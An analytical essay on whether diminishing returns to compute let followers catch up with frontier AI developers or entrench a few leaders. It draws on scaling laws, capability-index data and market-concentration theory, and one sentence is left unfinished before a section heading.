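# Do Diminishing Returns to Compute Favor a Few Frontier AI Developers or Let Others Catch Up?

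## How capability and cost grow with computing power

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models at a given time. Very few companies qualify. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps an index of model ability. Every model that set a new high on it between September 2024 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The other developers are followers, and their funding ranges from very little to a great deal.

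Developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more computing power (compute). The returns diminish because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the compute that the last step took. People disagree about whether this favors the leaders. It may protect them, since few companies can afford the next step, or it may let others catch up, since the leaders pay enormous sums for modest gains while cheaper chips and better methods help their followers improve. The answer matters to governments. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few wealthy actors will control any ability that stays concentrated, and that if ability spreads instead, regulation may need the compliance of many developers.

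### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The model's average prediction error is called its loss. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. For the transformer, the design behind most current language models, this is about six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

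A scaling law is a fitted formula that links compute to loss or to some other measure of ability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls as a power of compute:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 percent. These percentages were the same at every scale tested, which made further gains predictable but increasingly expensive. Kaplan and colleagues found no flattening at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero.

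Their advice on how to use more compute held up less well. They recommended using most of any increase to train a larger model, so that ten times the compute would go to a model with 5.5 times the parameters, trained on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they were. To test their rule, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, using the same amount of compute as an existing model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The gain came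 entirely from the training method, which any developer could learn from the paper and use for free.

Hoffmann and colleagues also gave loss a floor. In their formula,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss of an ideal predictor. More compute can reduce only the loss above E, because text is partly unpredictable. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from this work that halving a model's error takes roughly 90 times the compute.

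Both scaling laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers have since found that they can also scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, and inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer requests. A model that works longer on a problem tends to do better on it. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Since then the frontier has gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

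It is hard to say how much of that gain comes from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024 and observes that this roughly coincides with reasoning models and a heavier emphasis on reinforcement learning, but the first reasoning model came out five months later. Returns to inference compute diminish too. Fogelson and colleagues report that performance usually improves over a substantial range as a model makes more attempts at a task, then levels off.

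### Why ability follows the logarithm of compute

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a percentage score. A benchmark wears out once the best models approach 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. For a model with ability C and a benchmark with difficulty D,

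expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty of about 145. A model at 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI; at 150 it should score 59 percent and 72 percent. A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, and then rescales the results to give two models fixed scores: 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. There is no maximum. Globaia, which charts the index, shows Claude Fable 5.2 at the top in November 2026 with 174.

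The index is fitted only to benchmark scores, without compute or release dates, so any link between the index and compute would be a finding, not something built into the method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested for this link in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount, on average a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

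Epoch AI's public scores show a similar pattern, though they are noisy. Llama 3 70B took about 11 times the compute of Llama 3 8B and scores 6 points higher. In the next generation, the same two sizes are 10 points apart. The uncertainty on each score is about as large as these gaps, so the estimate can't reasonably be more precise than five to ten points per tenfold increase in compute. Individual benchmarks show the pattern over the middle of their range. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found a gain of about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP.

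Fogelson and colleagues offer an explanation for the logarithm. They assume that a correct answer requires a model to get T tokens right in a row, each independently. If L is the part of the loss above the floor, the chance of success is e^(−LT), and when errors are rare the error rate is close to L × T. Since L falls as a power of compute, the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Going from 10 percent errors to 5 takes the same 90-fold increase in compute as going from 2 percent to 1. By the same arithmetic, cutting errors to a tenth would take about three million times the compute. Tokens in a real answer are not independent, so the calculation illustrates a mechanism but deserves little weight as a forecast.

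The size of a step also depends on the unit used to measure capability. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, projected some years ago how often AI-written programs would pass their tests at different training budgets: about 65 percent at $10 million, 75 percent at $100 million, 80 percent at $1 billion and 90 percent at $1 trillion. Those steps shrink because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent. CSET added that actual records already beat the projection because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The ECI has no ceiling, and its steps stay equal. The steps grow on a third measure, the time horizon, which is tracked by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling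 of the time horizon. The same tenfold increase in compute can therefore appear as a shrinking gain in pass rate or as a doubling of the length of task a model can complete.

### What a frontier training run costs

Cost grows exponentially while the index grows only linearly. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. That estimate includes energy and the share of the chips' value that the run uses up, but not salaries, which made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports faster growth in training costs, at 3.5 times a year, and growth in training compute of 5 times a year since 2020.

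*The price of the frontier*, by Dror Poleg, gives some reason to doubt the higher number. It uses Epoch AI's data to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date, and finds that this cost grew roughly tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, or about 2 times a year. That figure is probably too low, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of the leading models of the past two years, so the data may leave out more expensive runs. Either way, the most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, up from less than a million a decade ago.

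A training run is only part of what a developer pays for. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### Three growth rates

A training run's results depend on its effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and data. The growth of effective compute depends on three separate rates, which differ in who benefits from them.

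| Growth rate | Newest estimate | Who gets the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the training run | 3.5 times a year | Only the developer that spends |
| Hardware per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023 | Any developer that can buy current chips |
| Algorithms, including data | About 6 times a year (range 1 to 50) | Any developer that learns the methods |

Raw compute is spending multiplied by compute per dollar. In published figures, spending grows 3.5 times a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49 times, so raw compute should grow about 5.2 times a year. This is close to the 5 times a year that Epoch AI measures directly.

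The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope between ability and log compute from the Llama models, then measured how far newer frontier models exceed the ability that their compute alone would predict. That excess grows every year, and they used the slope to convert the growth into an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The slope differs a lot between Llama generations, which is why the estimated factor ranges from 1 to 50. They also assumed that progress helps small and large runs equally, and did not have the data to check.

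Still, at 5 to 10 points per tenfold increase, a fivefold annual rise in raw compute would add about 3.5 to 7 points a year to the index, which is not negligible. The frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, so at least half of the recent rise must have come from something other than growth in raw training compute.

The straight line between ability and log compute holds for models that share a recipe, but it is a much weaker guide when comparing companies with different recipes. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and it scores 148. xAI's Grok 4, released the previous July, scores 147 and took nearly 90 times as much compute, according to a speculative estimate. Six months of general algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' central rate would account for a factor of about 2.5 in that gap. The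 rest could reflect a poor estimate, a wasteful training run at xAI, or Moonshot's use of stronger models' outputs.

### Gap and lag

How far a follower is behind the frontier can be described as a gap or a lag. The gap is the difference in score between a frontier model and the follower's model on the same date. The lag is the number of months since the frontier reached the follower's current score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the closed frontier by an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, according to Epoch AI's data.

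A simple model connects the lag to compute. Suppose that ability depends only on effective compute, that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G every year, and that a follower always has 1/k of what the leader has. The follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up the factor k, so the lag in years solves G^lag = k:

lag = ln k / ln G

A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute has k = 10. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms contribute another factor of 2.8, a cautious value well inside Ho and colleagues' range, then G = 14 and the lag is 2.30 / 2.64 = 0.87 years, or a little over 10 months. With their central estimate of 6 for algorithms, G is 30 and the lag drops to 8 months. Across their full range, the lag runs from 5 to 17 months.

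The formula holds whether ability rises with the logarithm of compute, its square root or some other function, provided that more effective compute always means more ability. How diminishing returns affect the gap in ability depends on the unit of measurement. With k fixed at 10, a follower stays 5 to 10 points behind on the ECI indefinitely. On a percentage benchmark, the same follower ends up level with the leader as both approach 100. On time horizon, it stays one or two doublings behind, which amounts to minutes when the leader's horizon is an hour and weeks when it is a few months.

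Whether followers catch up therefore depends not just on the logarithm but heavily on whether k stays constant, which requires the follower to raise its spending as fast as the leader does. A developer that spends the same amount on training every year gains only from improvements in hardware and algorithms. With the numbers above, its effective compute grows by a factor of about 4.2 a year, against 14 for the leader, so k more than triples annually. Each year, its lag lengthens by five or six months and its gap on the ECI widens by roughly 3 to 5 points. Yet Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap in loss between the same two developers eventually shrinks toward zero.

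## The case that followers catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same MIT researchers, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, is the source of the idea that the gap in loss closes. "Meek" models are those trained or run on a limited budget. Under the paper's assumptions, a leader can multiply its spending every year and still end up with almost no advantage over a developer that never raises its budget.

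### The gap in loss

They start from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, rewritten for a developer that divides its compute between parameters and text in the best proportion. Loss then depends on compute alone:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the floor. A leader and a follower each start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. By the formula, both are 0.85 above the floor.

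From then on, both get 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year from better hardware, and better algorithms make that compute go 2.8 times as far. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold annually and the leader's about 14-fold. After t years,

gap = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

The floor is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the difference between their losses. Each year the follower removes about 19 percent of its remaining loss above the floor, and the leader removes about 34 percent.

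| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap rises at first because the two developers start level and the leader improves faster. It later falls because the leader has little loss left to remove, so its 34 percent annual cut becomes smaller in absolute terms than the follower's 19 percent cut. The two cuts are equal after 3.3 years, at about 0.09 a year each. Eventually the leader is practically at the floor, and the gap is just the follower's remaining distance from it. By year ten the leader is spending 340,000 times as much as the follower for an advantage of 0.09. The follower is then where the leader was almost five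 years earlier, but the leader has reduced its loss very little in that time.

The date of the peak follows from setting the gap's rate of change to zero:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula, which measures time from when the follower's budget was last a frontier budget. For $1,000, that was around 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the gap in the model peaks in the early to mid 2020s. A developer that froze its budget at today's frontier level would fall further behind for about three years before the gap began to close. The gap would be smaller, though, peaking at about 0.03 if the developer started from 10^25 FLOP.

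The exponent strongly affects when the gap between leaders and followers peaks. With the shallower exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, about 0.05, the peak moves to roughly year ten. The earlier date from Hoffmann and colleagues' law is more credible because that law came from better training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also cite image classifiers, whose error rate follows the same kind of curve with an exponent of 0.35. At the same growth rates, the gap in image classification would peak after about a year and a half.

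Some of the other assumptions matter little. If the leader starts with 100 times the follower's compute, the gap begins at 0.43 but falls to 0.095 by year ten, compared with 0.088 without the head start. If the leader stops raising its spending after year five, the gap in year ten is 0.064. Gundlach and colleagues ran similar variations and came to the same view.

The model is much more sensitive to whether leaders share their algorithms. If they kept every improvement secret, so that the follower gained only from cheaper hardware, the same formula would give a gap that peaks at 0.55 in about year six and is still 0.49 in year ten. In their 2026 sequel, Fogelson and colleagues concede that secrecy could slow followers substantially, but they argue that convergence still happens in the long run as long as some progress reaches everyone. That is correct, though with hardware alone the follower's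 remaining loss would halve only every 13 years, so convergence could take a very long time.

### From loss to ability

A gap of 0.2 means that the leader gives the actual next token a probability about 22 percent higher than the follower does, on a geometric average over many tokens. A gap of 0.09 means a probability about 9 percent higher.

Gundlach and colleagues first translate loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. They estimate the loss of existing models from each model's size and training data, then fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. On this curve, the leader and the follower start with similar scores, diverge widely, and converge again near the top. The curve levels off at 80 percent because no model in their data scored higher.

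They then consider a task with several steps, all of which have to be right. A model that gets each step right with probability s completes a task of p steps with probability s^p. The more steps there are, the longer the leader's advantage lasts. Suppose the follower gets 90 percent of steps right and the leader 99 percent. The gap is 9 points on a single step, but on a ten-step task the follower succeeds 35 percent of the time and the leader 90 percent. Some years later the follower reaches 99 percent and the leader 99.9. The gap is then 9 points on the ten-step task and 54 points on a hundred-step task.

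In this example the leader's advantage moves to longer tasks instead of disappearing, which counts against the thesis that money buys no lasting lead. The same group drew a similar distinction between bounded and unbounded measures a year later. In the paper's chart, the peak advantage is smaller on tasks with more steps, but this comes from the 80 percent ceiling on per-step accuracy. A model at that ceiling completes only 33 percent of five-step tasks.

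Another approach compares the models' predictions directly, without benchmarks. Suppose an ideal observer sees both models' predictions for the same text and wants to know, with a 5 percent chance of error, which model predicts better. If the statistics of the text are stable, the average number of tokens the observer needs is about 2.65 divided by the loss gap. That is 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 in year ten and about 220 in year twenty. Gundlach and colleagues take the growing number as a sign that the two models become hard to tell apart. They do become harder to tell apart, but 30 tokens is only about one sentence. Real readers would need far more tokens, which the paper allows for with a slowdown factor. Specialized text requires fewer.

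Speculative sampling, a technique for running models more cheaply, provides some practical evidence that small and large models behave alike on most tokens. A small model drafts the text, and a large model replaces only the tokens that the draft got wrong. This saves money only if the two usually agree. But the large model's extra ability may lie in the few tokens where they disagree.

### Users who pay a fixed price

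Most people never train a model. They pay to use one, and for them Gundlach and colleagues expect convergence to come much sooner.

They consider a user who will pay one cent per million tokens. The price of running a model depends mainly on its size. They assume that the size this user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices are falling. A model with nine times the parameters should also train on nine times the text, so training it takes 81 times the compute. Algorithmic progress multiplies the user's effective compute by a further 2.8. The user's effective compute therefore grows about 227-fold a year against the leader's 14-fold, a relative gain of 16-fold. At that rate, a million-fold gap would close in five years, meaning that the user could then afford the leader's best model.

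For reasoning models, Gundlach and colleagues adopt a hypothesis from earlier work that doubling inference compute makes up for halving training compute, and vice versa. Inference compute would then have the same diminishing returns as training compute.

This is the most convincing part of the argument, but it applies to customers, not rival developers. Somebody has to train the large model before anyone can run a cheap version of it. If only the leaders do that, everyone may be able to use near-frontier AI while a few companies still set the terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* puts publicly available abilities at most a few months behind the frontier, partly because the leaders sell access to their own models.

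### The data

Gundlach and colleagues checked their predictions against data that they describe as sparse. For users, they compared the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price. They took the models from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and compared them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024 and then narrowed quickly. They had expected the most expensive systems to pull ahead by reasoning for longer, so the result is some evidence for their model.

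The check on training was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues had no estimates of training compute, so they used the number of parameters in open-weight models as a rough substitute. By that measure, small models either stayed the same distance behind the best models or fell further back. They point out that this could still fit their prediction, because the gap should widen until about 2027 if models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier in 2023. That starting date is hard to accept, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. With an earlier start, the gap should already have been shrinking.

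The number of parameters is also a poor guide to training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers that spend heavily on inference are better off training a smaller model on more text. Meta used more compute to train Llama 3 than Llama 2 but kept the size at 70 billion parameters. So the training check is weak evidence either way.

Newer data give the convergence view more support. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's rating advantage fell by 53 percent over the 10th-ranked model, 61 percent over the 20th and 66 percent over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the narrowing wasn't just the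 result of a few companies releasing many models.

Raman and colleagues also model when developers should converge, treating them as contestants who divide their investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics. They prove that the gaps close if returns to investment eventually fall to zero and developers improve fastest where they are furthest behind. Diminishing returns alone aren't enough, because developers can stay apart if their total investments diverge or if one is better at turning investment into ability. In the LM Arena data, developers tended to improve by 4.8 points more for every additional 10 points they trailed the leader in a category. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure.

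This supports Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion more than their mechanism. Many developers on LM Arena have been raising their spending, so they don't match the fixed-budget developers in the model. The ratings are also based on which answers people prefer, and people asking everyday questions may stop noticing differences that matter in harder work.

### What the model leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because of the target they are approaching. Predicting human text takes a limited number of abilities, and as models grow, the abilities they have yet to learn are narrower and rarer. This argument requires the target to stay fixed, but reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text that models generate) can move it, because a model may then learn skills that go beyond imitating people. The floor of 1.7 on text-prediction loss doesn't limit these skills,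 so a leader could keep acquiring them while the gap in loss closed.

They say plainly that they are uncertain about their model in these cases. To my mind

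## The case that a few developers entrench their lead

Gundlach and colleagues model how much ability a developer gets for its money, but not how the developer earns that money back, which is where the case for entrenchment starts. A training run costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. If the run costs $500 million, a developer with 10 million customers has to recover $50 from each, while one with 500 million customers has to recover $1. The larger developer can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on a better model.

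### Costs, inputs and the risk of tipping

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. Pretraining is a large fixed cost. Epoch AI put the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023. Fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each use the model is adapted to. Inference adds a low cost for each request. This structure gives developers economies of scale, because average cost falls as they add customers. It also gives them economies of scope, because one model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in code, and so earn money in many markets from a single pretraining run.

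The inputs to training also favor companies that are already large. Korinek and Vipra expect access to compute to remain a bottleneck. Data is getting harder to collect. In the US, 79 percent of news sites block OpenAI's web crawlers, while Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms. Developers can generate synthetic data instead, but that takes more compute. Talented researchers want to work with plenty of compute and other strong researchers, so a new company usually has to hire from the leaders and pay extra to do it.

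A market tips when a company's size keeps adding to its advantage until most of its rivals give up. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies entered and lost money for years, and only one or a few survived. Several forces drove that process. Economies of scale and scope are just as large in AI, but network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Data from users helps improve a model, but it isn't the main source of quality, and the economist Joshua Gans has shown that it can even favor followers if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. Customers' reluctance to switch protects leaders in both industries. A force specific to AI is that a developer with better models can use them to build the next one faster.

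Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, is a separate concern. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in AI developers that use their clouds. A company in this position could deny rivals the chips, cloud capacity or data they need. It can also put its models into products that people already use, as Google and Microsoft have done with email and office software. Integration may also benefit customers, because an integrated company doesn't have to pay a supplier's markup.

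Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but that better models also enlarge the market. They don't know whether costs or the market will grow faster, so they don't predict that the market will tip. Older economic theory implies that a larger market may not support more developers, because developers' spending will grow along with it.

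### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

Economists call a cost sunk if a firm can't recover it by leaving the market. In many industries, technology sets this cost. A cement company needs a plant of a certain size, and when the market doubles there is room for more plants. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) contrasts such industries with those where firms choose how much to sink, usually on advertising or research, and spend more when the market is bigger. Training compute is largely a cost of this second kind. A company can sell a language model without a $500 million training run, but it may need one to sell the best model.

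Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, explains the result with a simple model from the economist Richard Schmalensee. Each firm pays an entry cost F and then chooses an amount A to spend on attracting customers. The price is fixed, and M is the total margin in the market, meaning sales revenue minus the cost of serving customers. A firm's market share is

share = A^γ / (the sum of A^γ over all firms),

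where γ measures how strongly customers respond to spending. With n identical firms, each one spends until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of margin:

A = M × γ(n − 1) / n²

New firms enter until there is no profit left, so M/n − A − F = 0. Substituting for A gives

(1 − γ)/n + γ/n² = F/M

As the market grows, F/M shrinks toward zero. The number of firms then rises without limit if γ is 1 or less, but never exceeds γ/(γ − 1) if γ is between 1 and 2.

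| Total margin (multiple of entry cost) | Firms if γ = 0.5 | Firms if γ = 1.5 | Spending per firm if γ = 1.5 (multiple of entry cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 51 | 2.8 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 3.0 | 334 |

When γ is 1.5, a market 100 times larger supports less than one extra firm, while each firm's spending rises about 90-fold. The firms spend nearly their whole margin competing, which leaves too little to support a fourth firm.

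Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, show that price competition can limit the number of firms even when fixed costs are tiny. In their model, products differ only in quality, so everyone would choose the better one at equal prices. If a better product costs little more per unit to make, every customer would prefer it even if all the products sold at unit cost. The best firms then compete their prices down so far that nobody would buy a worse product even at cost, and the makers of worse products leave. The maximum number of survivors depends on customers' tastes and incomes, and neither lower fixed costs nor a larger market raises it. Shaked and Sutton call this a natural oligopoly and expect it mainly where firms improve quality through research or other fixed costs.

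Their result allows any number of firms to sell an identical basic product at cost, alongside the few that sell better products at a profit. That looks a lot like a market in which many companies host the same open-weight models cheaply while a few developers charge more for frontier models.

Newspapers and restaurants provide a good test of the theory. A better newspaper needs more reporters, whose salaries don't depend on how many copies it sells, while a better restaurant meal needs better ingredients and more labor for every customer. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2002) compared the two industries across US metropolitan areas using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The average was 6,922 for newspapers and 162 for restaurants. Some of that difference has nothing to do with how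 firms produce quality, but the effect of market size is harder to attribute to other causes. In the 2010 version of the paper, larger cities have better newspapers but not much more variety, whereas their restaurants cover a wider range of quality.

The pattern extends to other industries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of Sutton's predictions. Minimum concentration was higher in markets where firms choose their sunk costs, and it fell more slowly as those markets grew.

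Pretraining is a fixed cost, like a newspaper's reporting, but a reasoning model's extra work on each request adds to the cost of every answer, as better ingredients add to the cost of every restaurant meal. If a reasoning model and a cheaper model both sold at cost, many people with easy questions would prefer the cheaper one. Shaked and Sutton's condition, that every buyer would choose the better product at those prices, would then fail.

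The evidence on how fast costs rise with quality is mixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that reasoning models were priced on average 31.5 times as high per token as other models between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Du attributes this gap to market power, because DeepSeek priced R1 at $0.55 per million tokens when OpenAI's o1 was priced at $15. That suggests that the cost per token rises only slowly with quality. But reasoning models also use more tokens per answer, which a price per token doesn't capture.

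### When the next step pays

A worked example shows what diminishing returns do to this competition. Suppose that a developer has trained a model for $500 million, and that spending ten times as much, $5 billion, would buy one more step in quality. Customers would pay an extra $60 a year for the better model, which stays ahead for one year, and the cost of serving them doesn't change. The extra $4.5 billion pays off if the developer has at least

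$4.5 billion / $60 = 75 million customers.

The next step costs an extra $45 billion and is worth the same $60 to each customer, so it needs 750 million customers to break even. The step after that needs 7.5 billion, most of the world's population.

Diminishing returns can strengthen a leader because each step costs far more than the last, and only a company with a very large customer base can recover the money. A developer with 10 million customers can't afford even the first $4.5 billion step, since it would earn back only $600 million. If returns didn't diminish and every step cost $500 million, about 8 million customers would be enough to justify each one, and the same developer could afford every step that a developer with a billion customers could.

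A second developer of the same size may not be able to follow either. If the market has 100 million customers, one developer can take the first step profitably. But two developers that split it evenly would each earn only $3 billion on an investment of $4.5 billion, even if they never undercut each other's prices.

Diminishing returns also limit how far the leader gets. A developer with a tenth of the leader's customers ends up one step behind, or 5 to 10 points on the ECI, no matter how much the market grows. The outcome then depends on how much business a one-step lead brings in.

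Schmalensee's γ measures how strongly a firm's sales depend on how much it spends relative to its rivals. In his formula, a firm that spends ten times as much as a rival sells 10^γ times as much, which is about 3 times as much if γ is 0.5 and 32 times as much if γ is 1.5. The market stays concentrated as it grows only if γ is greater than 1, so that spending ten times as much as a rival brings in more than ten times the rival's sales. The logarithmic link between compute and ability isn't enough to determine γ, which also depends on how customers respond to better models.

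### What the concentration indices measure

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. In 2023, US antitrust agencies lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

Du estimates that the concentration index for companies selling access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 percent within 18 months. The four largest companies still hold 81 percent, down from about 95. Du describes the market as now only moderately concentrated, but that relies on an old threshold, and the market is still highly concentrated under the current one.

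Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports much lower figures for other parts of the industry.

| What the shares count | Date | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' shares of the market for running models (Du) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Providers' shares of usage on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Companies' shares of cloud infrastructure revenue (Akimitsu) | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
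| Developers' shares of frontier models released (Akimitsu) | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |

OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Its largest provider has 19 percent of usage, and every other provider has less than 16 percent. But its customers can switch models easily, and these figures measure usage rather than spending. Chinese open-weight models, many of them cheap, account for about 66 percent of usage. The figures therefore probably understate the leaders' share of the money spent on AI, which funds the next training run.

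The index for frontier models is an even weaker measure of entrenchment, because it counts releases. A developer with ten models nobody uses gets ten times the weight of a developer with one very popular model. The 2025 sample has 164 models and covers a much broader group of developers than the three that have set new highs on the ECI.

The cloud index is relevant to vertical integration. Three companies have 63 percent of cloud revenue, which is a large share but below the agencies' threshold. Revenue, however, is only a proxy for the computing capacity each company controls, and the industry is far more concentrated further up the supply chain. Akimitsu's index is 8,100 for the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

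The market has not tipped so far. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together received 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. If the market were tipping, it should have become more concentrated.

The fall in concentration is much weaker evidence against Sutton's theory, which predicts a floor under concentration. A market that starts with one dominant firm can become less concentrated for years before it reaches the floor. Du's index fell by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and 204 in the third, as one would expect if it were approaching a floor near 2,000. Three years are too few to be confident of this, especially in a market that changes so quickly.

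Schmalensee's model gives a rough upper limit on γ, which measures how strongly customers respond to spending. If the market had settled at the equivalent of 4.8 equal firms, γ could be at most about 1.26, and at 8.7 firms it could be at most 1.13. Either figure would allow a permanent oligopoly, but with more firms than the three in the example. The calculation assumes that every firm covers its costs, which is doubtful. Korinek and Vipra cite many observers who thought in 2024 that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, let alone training them.

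### Price wars and the return on a lead

Those low prices are the basis of the main objection to the case for entrenchment. When two companies sell the same product, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls until it covers only the cost of serving them, leaving nothing to pay for training. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

Korinek and Vipra thought that the AI market was close to this in November 2024. The best model on LM Arena led the second by 37 points, which meant that people preferred its answer only about 55 percent of the time. They preferred it to the answer from the fourth-placed developer's model 58 percent of the time. Du finds that the price of a million input tokens fell 600-fold between GPT-3 in June 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, even though Gemini was far more capable. The price of economy models halves roughly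 every 1.1 years.

A price war increases the number of customers a leader needs. In the worked example, the developer charged each customer an extra $60 over the year before rivals caught up. If the extra charge lasts only four months, the recent average lag of open-weight models, each customer pays $20 extra, and the step needs 225 million customers instead of 75 million.

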